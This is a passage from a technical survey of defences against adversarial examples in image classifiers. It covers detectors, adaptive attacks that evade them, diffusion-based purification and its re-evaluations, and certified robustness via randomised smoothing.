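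The Mahalanobis detector uses attacked images as well as clean ones. Rojas (2025) explains in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* that it combines the distances from different layers using a regression fitted to images from the fast gradient sign method. A related detector, LID, estimates how many dimensions the data occupy around an input, and its final step also needs attacked images. Some other detectors use attacked images from the start, training a second network to tell them from clean ones.

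Feature squeezing needs no training. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it, with fewer colour levels or smoothed pixels. If a delicate perturbation caused the label, simplifying the image will probably destroy it, and the classifier's outputs will differ. The detector's score, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the largest difference between the class probabilities for the original and those for any copy. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceeded it. The best combination of simplifications for CIFAR-10 caught 84.5% of successful attacks and flagged 4.9% of clean images, but it caught only 21% of successful images from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks. Xu and colleagues also chose this combination by its results against the eleven attacks in the test, so the attacks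 were not entirely unknown when the detector was designed.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Four of the ten learned from attacked images. The others mostly relied on statistics of clean images, or on checks such as whether blurring the image changes the classifier's answer.

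Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it except its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. All three used their own attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong label.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. One detector that reads the classifier's inner layers had caught 99% of images from simpler attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% while also flagging 28% of clean images. Feinman's density detector failed on CIFAR-10 because the attacked image had a higher density than its clean original 80% of the time.

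For the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner added the detector to the attack's objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ ℓ_class(x′) + ℓ_det(x′) ]

Here x is the clean image and x′ the attacked one. The term ℓ_class is large while the classifier scores another label above the attacker's target, and ℓ_det is large while the detector flags the image. The constant c sets the weight of these two terms relative to the size of the change. With the density detector, ℓ_det reached zero only once the attacked image looked more typical than half of the clean training images.

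None of the ten detectors withstood this attacker. The table shows how much larger the average change to the input, measured by ℓ2 distance, had to be for four of them than for an undefended classifier.

| Detector | Learns from attacked images | Increase on MNIST | Increase on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attacked" class in the classifier | Yes | 10% | Under 5% |
| Second network reading inner layers | Yes | Not measured | 34% |
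| Density in the last hidden layer | No | 86% | Fails even against an unaware attacker |
| Random dropout | No | 80% | About fivefold |

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector they had not completely broken. This detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags the input if the answers vary. It caught 60% of the images from their first informed attack. They then searched for changes that produced the wrong label in many of these randomly reduced networks at once, and 98% of these succeeded. The average change on CIFAR-10 had an ℓ2 size of 1.1, more than twice the usual limit of 0.5, although a person still could not see it. Dropout might have offered some protection within the 0.5 limit, but an attacker who accepts any wrong label would need a smaller change than one who wants a particular label.

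Carlini and Wagner tested MagNet, which was not one of the ten, in a separate paper, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). They assumed the attacker did not know the defender's autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own and searched for images that each fooled all 32. These images got past the defender's version 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.30 to 0.45, which is still within the usual budget. Choosing an autoencoder at random therefore offers little protection, because the same image can fool most of them.

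An attacker may not even need to know that the detector exists. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked an undefended classifier with a method that limits the sum of all pixel changes. The resulting images also got past MagNet, though the attack took no account of it. The original MagNet tests used three other ways of measuring the change, and their results did not carry over to this one.

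### Why looking clean is easy to fake

To get past a detector, an attacker needs only one image within the budget that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, and gradient descent can search for an image that meets both conditions. Fitting the detector to clean data does little to prevent such images because, like standard training, it constrains the model only where clean data fall.

The detector may also depend on non-robust features, which are properties that are informative on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Carlini and Wagner found this in a detector that uses principal component analysis, which re-expresses each image as a sum of standard patterns, ordered by how much they vary in the data. On MNIST, attacked images used the last patterns far more than clean images did. MNIST centres its digits, so the border of a clean image is almost always pure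 black, and the attack had left faint marks there. The detector had learned this quirk of the dataset, and an attacker can evade it by not changing how much an image uses the last patterns. The difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame.

Feature squeezing can fail in a similar way. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) searched for images that kept their wrong label after simplification, and succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. The attacked CIFAR-10 images had a lower average disagreement score (0.168) than the clean originals (0.225), and the detector treats a lower score as a sign that an image is clean.

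Xu and colleagues replied that He's team had beaten only one configuration. With their own MNIST model and a much stricter threshold, the attack's success rate fell to 68%, and to 1% once they limited the change to any pixel to 0.3. The 1% figure is weak evidence of robustness, because He's attack minimises ℓ2 distance and Xu and colleagues clipped its output to the limit afterwards. A proper test would search for the best attack within the limit. Xu's team did not repeat its test on colour images. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later got past the combined detector by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

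Using several detectors together does not solve the problem either. He et al. combined the density detector with two detectors trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images and rejected an input if any of the three flagged it. The average change an attacker needed rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images built to fool either of the other two detectors also fooled the density detector more than 90% of the time.

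### A robust detector is half a robust classifier

Each of these failures concerns a particular detector, and a better one might still exist. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result about all of them. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject. It is robust on a clean image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Anyone who has such a detector can turn it into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at ε/2. Given an input z, the new classifier does the following:

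1. It runs the detector on z and returns the label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects z, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.

Suppose z is an attacked copy of x, at most ε/2 away from it. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is within range and is accepted. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

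The search in the second step is too slow to be practical for a neural network, so the classifier is useful only for checking claims about detectors. It needs no more training data than the detector did, and a detector's published results imply how robust the classifier would be. Tramèr worked out this implied robustness for 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them it was far beyond the best robust classifiers of the time. For example, the reported results for the Mahalanobis detector amount to at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255 on CIFAR-10. They therefore imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best had 59%. Either the detector implied an unrecognised breakthrough in classification, or the attacks used to test it were too weak. Weak attacks are much more likely, because most of the 14 detectors had faced only fixed attacks that took no account of the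 detector.

Tramèr concedes that no proof rules out a classifier that good if computing time is unlimited, which leaves room to defend these detectors. But he argues that robust classifiers appear to lack data, not computation. Adversarial training already gets 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the errors appear on new images.

Detection could still help somewhat under the theorem. A converse result shows how to turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε. The best classifier Tramèr cites for 4/255 had about 79% robust accuracy, so a detector built from it could in principle reach the same robust accuracy at 8/255. But the detector would reject every clean image on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy would also be only about 79%.

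### What false alarms cost

Even if attackers could not evade a detector, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of clean inputs. It catches 95 attacks but also flags 49,995 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. Xu and colleagues note that most inputs in practice are harmless, so they fixed the false-alarm rate instead of maximising the detector's overall accuracy.

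A stricter limit on false alarms lets more attacks through. When Xu and colleagues lowered their detector's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.9% to 1.28% to match MagNet's, it caught 61.9% of successful attacks, down from 84.5%. MagNet caught 50.5% of the same attacks.

If a rejected clean image counts as an error, a 5% false-alarm rate lowers clean accuracy by up to five percentage points. The adversarially trained MeanSparse model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best standard model, so a clean-data detector does not necessarily lose much less clean accuracy than adversarial training. Rejecting an input does less harm than mislabelling it when a person can review it, but someone then has to review 50,000 inputs.

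Alarms are more useful when an attacker has to make many attempts. Xu and colleagues flagged 22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10, several times the rate for clean images. An online service's operator could count the alarms for each account and block accounts with too many. That would help against attackers who probe the live service, but not against those who prepare an image elsewhere and submit it once.

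### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, still lists density and Mahalanobis methods among the main approaches, and notes that adaptive attacks often get past detectors that looked reliable. Several new detectors have gone back to using attacked inputs in their design. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) protects models that process images and text. It uses clean images to set its threshold at a 2% false-alarm rate, but attacked images to select the internal features it monitors. *Learning to Verify* (2026) trains its detector on PGD images and tests it against adaptive attacks. The detector still flags 5.1% to 5.6% of clean inputs.

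Rojas's master's thesis at Leiden University stayed closer to the original idea. Its detector adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. Ten small "student" networks learn to reproduce the internal features that a larger "teacher" network computes from clean images. On an unfamiliar image, the students should reproduce those features poorly and their outputs should differ from one another, so the anomaly score adds the students' error to the variation among them. The students never train on attacked images, but Rojas used images attacked with the fast gradient sign method to choose which version of their weights to keep.

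Against PGD attacks that ignored the detectors, the students did slightly better than the Mahalanobis detector on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The Mahalanobis detector was clearly better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rojas then added the anomaly score to the attack's objective and tried twelve weights for it, with each detector set to flag 10% of clean images. The students had an advantage under this attack only on SVHN, where it succeeded about 20% of the time against them and almost always against the three rival detectors. The attack had a very high success rate against every detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it failed against all of them on MNIST.

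The SVHN result is the most encouraging one here for a detector trained on clean data, but the attack was modest. It took 20 steps from a single starting point, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed 500 steps and several refinements to break the multi-resolution defence. Rojas acknowledges that a longer search might succeed more often, and cites computing time as the reason for not running one. The MNIST result has a further weakness, because the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1, a third of the limit that Xu and colleagues call reasonable for that dataset.

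*USAD* (2026) tests inputs in batches rather than one at a time, because an oddity too slight to see in one image can become clear across many. Against PGD attacks also optimised to minimise its test statistic, it detected 81.8% of batches of ten attacked images, and detection improved with larger batches. This is a considerable advance on an older batch test in Carlini and Wagner's study, which missed their attack on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. The method suits a service that receives many attacked images together, but an attacker who needs only one image to succeed can send it alone.

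## Restoring attacked inputs with generative models trained on clean data

A purifier alters an input so that it resembles clean data, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The user still gets an answer, whereas a detector that rejects a suspicious input gives none. Most purifiers since MagNet's reformer have used generative models, which learn from clean images how to produce new ones.

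Purification is the best case for clean-data defences. An attacker can push an image away from the clean data in countless ways, but a purifier only has to model the clean data, because it moves every input back there. On the simulated data of Li and colleagues, for example, replacing each input with the nearest cluster centre would undo the attack on their network, and any other attack of the same length, without using examples of either. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that a purifier can protect a classifier already in use, because it requires no knowledge of the classifier.

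Like a detector, a purifier for photographs has to learn from examples what clean data look like. An attacker who knows about the purifier can attack it and the classifier together. Most disagreement about purification is over how well these joint attacks work.

### Early purifiers, masked gradients and two remedies

In 2018 Samangouei and colleagues built Defense-GAN on a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns lists of random numbers into images. Defense-GAN searches for the list whose image is closest to the input, and classifies that image instead. At about the same time, Song and colleagues proposed PixelDefend, which uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so gives every image a probability. PixelDefend makes small changes to the input that raise this probability.

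An attacker cannot easily compute a gradient through either procedure, because a long search and a series of pixel-by-pixel choices are both hard to differentiate. Researchers call this gradient masking, which makes the classifier's errors harder to find without removing them. Randomness has a similar effect, since a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described two ways round the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, runs the real purifier g on the image but uses a simple stand-in for it when computing the gradient. A purified image usually looks much like the original, so the simplest stand-in is one that changes nothing:

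∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker purifies the image, finds the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the purified copy, and moves the original image in that direction.

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. The attacker runs the defence N times with fresh random draws and averages the gradients:

gradient ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(gᵢ(x)), y)

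Zhang and colleagues used this kind of averaging against the multi-resolution defence.

Both early purifiers lost much of their accuracy to these adaptive attacks, as Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) recount in *PurSAMERE*. Nie and colleagues list PixelDefend at 95% clean accuracy and 9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### DiffPure

Nie and colleagues blamed such failures partly on weak generative models, and turned to diffusion models, which produce much better images. To train a diffusion model, one takes clean images, adds random noise of varying strength, and teaches a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time until a new image appears. Their defence, DiffPure, uses only the last part of that process:

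1. Choose a time t* between 0, which means no noise, and 1, which means pure noise.
2. Add the corresponding amount of noise to the input xₐ in a single step: x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε. Here ε is random normal noise, and α falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1.
3. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0. Each small step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
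4. Give the result to a standard classifier.

The noise in step 2 is meant to mask the perturbation. For attacks of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1, where α is about 0.9. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1. On that scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, more than five times the largest change the attacker can make to any one value. Nie and colleagues also proved that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images grow steadily more alike as t* increases.

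A diffusion model trained on clean images also learns from noisy versions of them, which cover a much wider region than the clean images do. This weakens the premise that training on clean data constrains a model only where those data fall.

The proof does not establish how similar the two distributions are at t* = 0.1, and a simple calculation gives reason for caution. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a length of about 3.3 on the rescaled image, while the noise in the attack's direction is only about 0.32. The noise hides the change to each pixel but not the overall pattern. DiffPure therefore relies on the denoising network to remove the pattern, and an attacker can look for patterns that the network leaves in place or makes worse.

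### More noise removes more of the image

Noise destroys detail in the picture along with the attack. For a clean image x, an attack δ and a purified result x̂, Nie and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(1/α(t*) − 1) + C₂ · ln(1/α(t*))

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t*. With no noise, α is 1, the last two terms vanish, and the output is just the attacked image. Both terms grow as t* increases. This is only an upper limit on the damage, but experiments confirm the trend. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a modified diffusion purifier, reports that raising the noise from 100 to 150 steps increased robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. Beyond about 200 steps, robust accuracy falls as well, according to Lee and Kim (2023) in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

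The best amount of noise also depends on the attack. In tests by Nie and colleagues, it was t* = 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for StAdv, which warps the image. A defender who has no attacked images cannot find these values, and Lee and Kim say the same of all the settings of a diffusion purifier. DiffPure's network learns only from clean data, but whoever chooses the noise level still has to guess how large the attacks will be.

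### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against three kinds of attack, none of which was used to train its network. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with published figures for adversarially trained models that use the same ResNet-50 architecture. They measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on 512 test images, with t* = 0.125 throughout.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
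|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training, meant for unseen attacks | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure ranked first in every column of the results table, even against models trained on the attack used in the test. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, it reached 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra data reached 87.5% and 65.2%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.9%, against 37.9% for the best adversarially trained model. If these figures had held up, a defence trained only on clean data would have beaten adversarial training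 on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Another experiment by Nie and colleagues already gave a reason for doubt. When they used a version of the reverse process that adds no fresh noise, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, while robust accuracy dropped to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness makes a defence stronger, but it could equally mean that the randomness was hindering their attack.

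### Re-evaluations with better gradients

A proper attack on DiffPure requires the gradient through the whole reverse process. The usual method stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can exhaust a graphics card's memory when there are dozens of steps. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. In practice, the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

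Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with gradients computed directly through a version of its process with fewer denoising steps. They ran PGD for 200 steps on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, averaging 20 random draws for each gradient. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the same kind of attack used the adjoint method and 81.5% under BPDA. AutoAttack with the direct gradients reduced accuracy only to 63.6%, so the standard test was also too weak for this defence.

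BPDA could even hide large differences between purifiers. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, steers the restored image back towards the input to preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared two ways of steering with none at all:

| GDMP steers by | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Pixel differences | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
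| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

When the attack uses better gradients than BPDA provides, each gain in clean accuracy from the steering comes with a large loss of robustness, presumably because a purifier that preserves more of the input also preserves more of the attack. Under BPDA, the steering seems to improve clean accuracy without this loss.

These results reversed the comparison on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training was now more robust than DiffPure. Lee and Kim list DiffPure at 90.1% clean and 46.8% robust accuracy, compared with 87.5% and 66.0% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet the two approaches were still about equally robust, and DiffPure was 7.6 points more accurate on clean images. Lee and Kim also found that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers less robust, whereas Nie and colleagues had found that it made them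 more robust. The robust accuracy of one such classifier fell from 69.0% to 58.2% when a diffusion purifier was added.

Later work replaced the shortened process with full gradients. *ADBM* measured 45.8% for DiffPure. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in earlier programs for computing these gradients. In one program, rounding could make the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purifier. After correcting the faults, *DiffBreak* measured 48.1% on 256 images with only 10 attack steps.

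Their most striking case was MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which common software omits by default. The original attack therefore had no useful gradient, and MimicDiffusion appeared to have 92.7% robust accuracy. Against an attack with working gradients, a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each image was correct 25.8% of the time.

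*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) solves the memory problem by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing one denoising step at a time while working backwards, which roughly doubles the running time. On 510 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure had 41.8% robust accuracy under this full-gradient attack. The robust accuracy of an older purifier, which takes 1,500 small random steps guided by an energy-based model, fell from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.1% under the full-gradient attack.

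Du and colleagues also varied the purifier's clean training data. Robust accuracy was 35.5% with a diffusion purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. When the training pictures showed food, clean accuracy was still 82.8%, but robust accuracy fell to 7.7%, so a purifier needs clean data of roughly the right kind.

### When a random defence counts as correct

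DiffPure can label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy depends on how many runs are counted. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected that testing with a single run doesn't account for attackers who resubmit an image after it fails. They counted the defence as successful only if every run gave the right label. Kassis and colleagues used this rule with ten runs and proposed a majority vote as a better way to deploy the defence.

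The table lists estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the attacks average gradients over random draws, and the classifiers are WideResNets of two sizes.

| Evaluation | Attack and gradients | Test images | A label counts if it is correct in | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint method | 512 | One run | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened process | 512 | One run | 46.8% |
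| *ADBM* | PGD, full gradients | 512 | One run | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 256 | One run | 48.1% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD, exact gradients | 510 | The average of 50 runs | 41.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 256 | Most of ten runs | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 256 | All ten runs | 17.2% |

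By chance, a result from about 500 images can be off by about four points either way, and one from 256 images by about six, so the three single-run estimates since 2023 agree within that margin. The drop to 17.2% comes mainly from the stricter rule. The 17.2% figure is relevant for a spam filter, where a sender can keep trying, but it is too low for a system that sees each image once.

The rule for scoring repeated runs can affect measured accuracy more than the attack does. *DiffAttack* (2023) proposed an attack designed to also disrupt the intermediate images, and reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues tested images from the same attack with 50 runs each and obtained 61.6%. Kassis and colleagues ran the attack with corrected gradients, required all ten runs to be correct, and obtained 15.6%.

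Some of the other published figures come from very few images. Du and colleagues report 22% and 34% accuracy for DiffPure with two ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, but they used only 100 images, so chance alone could shift either figure by eight or nine points. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with the second classifier on 256 images and found 29.7% accuracy by majority vote and 12.1% when all eight runs had to be correct. In a separate CIFAR-10 table, Du and colleagues report about 57% for DiffPure, well above their main result, but from just 60 images.

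### How much of the protection is randomness

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the defender's random draws in advance. The purifier then behaves like a fixed function, so the attacker does not need to average over draws. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.8%. In a similar test, Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that robust accuracy fell to 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% under EOT.

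Liu and Wei also found that purification does not restore the original picture. Attacked CIFAR-10 images were at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1 from their clean originals before purification and about 3.6 after it. The reverse process replaces lost detail with plausible new detail that varies between random draws. This may help explain why BPDA works so badly here, since its simplest form assumes that the purifier barely changes the image.

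According to Liu and Wei, the purifier protects the classifier by compressing the differences between neighbouring inputs, including the difference an attacker introduces. For a fixed set of random draws, inputs scattered about 1.0 from an image came out only 0.24 from their centre, a reduction by a factor of about four. With less noise, the purifier compressed the differences less and robust accuracy under fixed randomness was lower, for example 8.6% at 50 steps.

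Liu and Wei attribute the rest of the measured robustness to gradient masking. The best attacks for two different sets of random draws were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. EOT raised the similarity only to 0.17.

An attacker cannot normally know the defender's next random draws, though, so the 24% figure is too pessimistic for a service that keeps them secret, and randomness can help protect such a service. But Liu and Wei expect averaging over many more draws to produce stronger attacks, so the 42% to 48% from recent tests remains an upper bound.

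Secret randomness also did not help against an attack by Kassis and colleagues that alters broad areas of a picture smoothly, within a limit on visible difference instead of an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs. An adversarially trained network scored 0.8%, so the result does not favour either approach, but it does contradict the hope that purification works regardless of the type of attack.

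Their explanation is that the purifier's denoising network makes errors, as any network does. An attacker with accurate gradients can search for inputs that the network turns into convincing images of the wrong class.

### Newer purifiers and the return of attacked inputs

Defenders have responded by removing the randomness, changing the generative model, or giving up on clean data alone. (Another line of work uses diffusion models to prove that no small change can alter the label.)

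Hoang and colleagues' PurSAMERE uses no secret randomness. It searches near the input for an image that a denoising network reconstructs well after noise is added, and prefers images for which small shifts have little effect on reconstruction quality. They report 69.1% robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, with 85.7% clean accuracy. Restricting the search to a smaller neighbourhood raised clean accuracy to 91.2% but cut robust accuracy to 48.2%.

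However, every white-box test of PurSAMERE relied on BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in, which Hoang and colleagues chose because their search is hard to differentiate. The same approximation gave GDMP a robust accuracy of 75.6%, when the true figure was at most 24.1%. A stronger test of PurSAMERE looks feasible, since Du and colleagues computed exact gradients through 1,500 purification steps. Until someone runs one, the 69.1% is weak evidence of robustness.

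Image compression can also purify inputs without randomness. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compressed and restored ImageNet pictures before classifying them. Compression models that fill in realistic detail did better than those that only stay close to the original. With a ResNet-50 and an attack budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 21.2% with the realistic version of one model and 8.6% with the version that only stays close to the original. To check for masked gradients, they also trained a second network to imitate each compressor and attacked through it. Their attacks generally took only 10 steps, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

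Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) report stronger results in *AMRM-Pure*. Their purifier hides patches of an image, has a network fill them in from the rest, and adjusts the image until the reconstructions are good. An attack disrupts the relationships the network finds between patches, so the reconstructions are poor at first. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, the better of two versions reached 92.0% clean accuracy and 50.6% robust accuracy under 200-step PGD with full gradients and 20 random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.2% under a similar attack, even with a larger classifier.

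Some researchers use a diffusion model itself as the classifier. This diffusion classifier adds noise to the image and checks, for each possible label, how well the model predicts that noise when given the label. It returns the label with the smallest error. This removes the need for a fragile standard classifier, but the diffusion model has to run for every label, and an attacker again has to obtain gradients through a long random calculation. Newer designs such as IDC, which Dou and colleagues cite, are mainly meant to reduce the computation required.

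The largest improvements come from training the purifier for the classification task. In AToP, Lin and colleagues fine-tune a purifier on attacked images so that the classifier labels the restored versions correctly. Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned their purifier, AMRM-Pure, with a classification loss, which raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1% and clean accuracy to 93.1%. Under AutoAttack they report 75.8%, compared with 63.4% for an adversarially trained network. However, they acknowledge that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models, and the 62.1% from their own stronger test is slightly below that network's score.

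*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also adds adversarial perturbations to the diffusion model's training. When the attacker knew everything about a purifier whose reverse process adds no fresh noise, this training raised robust accuracy from 5.0% to 39.2%. For the version that does add fresh noise, accuracy rose only from 16.8% to 17.1%. This method and AToP may still resist attacks they were not trained on, but they are no longer defences trained only on clean data.

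## Guarantees against any perturbation up to a fixed size

Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy fell as attacks on it improved, and a better attack could lower them again. A proof that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer avoids this problem, because it covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

### Testing and verification

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, June 2017) distinguishes testing a model from verifying it. Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and looking for errors. Finding n errors shows that there are at least n, but security requires confidence that there are at most n. Verification is an argument that covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones.

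Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label under perturbations of size up to r. At r = 0 it equals clean accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas testing with an attack gives only an upper bound. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is therefore at most clean accuracy minus certified accuracy.

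For years, verification worked only on small networks. The first system Goodfellow and Papernot describe, from 2010, handled fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. By 2019, exact methods, which determine whether any attack within the size limit succeeds, could handle networks with about 100,000 neuron outputs. That was still too few for a good ImageNet classifier.

Goodfellow and Papernot also identified two limits that faster verification would not remove. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and nobody can list all the images a model will be given. The neighbourhood is also somewhat arbitrary, because the set of images that keep the original's label is larger and less regular in shape than the set that small perturbations can produce.

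### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the limit on network size by proving nothing about the network itself. They used it as a component, called the base classifier, in a new classifier that works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh normal noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value of each copy.
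2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
3. Return the label that receives the most votes.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority label stays the same under any change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normal random variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. The theorem holds for any base classifier, however it was designed or trained.

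With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius is

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

As with DiffPure, the noise hides the attack's change to each pixel but not its overall pattern. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise typically has a length of about 28, but its standard deviation along the attack's direction is only 0.5.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that could have produced these votes. Its errors all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. If 1% of the noisy copies fall beyond this boundary, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the clean image. An attack of length 0.5 moves the copies one standard deviation closer, which still leaves 91% of them with the right label. At length 1.16 the vote is tied. Any other base classifier consistent with the original votes would give the right label at least as many votes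 under attack. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because this worst classifier would fail just beyond R.

A radius of 1.16 is more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but it does not cover the usual ℓ∞ budget, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74. In ℓ∞ terms, it covers changes of up to about 5.3/255 per value. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with the same noise would require the base classifier to mislabel no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000.

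### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 new ones to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds. They set pB to one minus that value. If the value was one half or less, the procedure abstained. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

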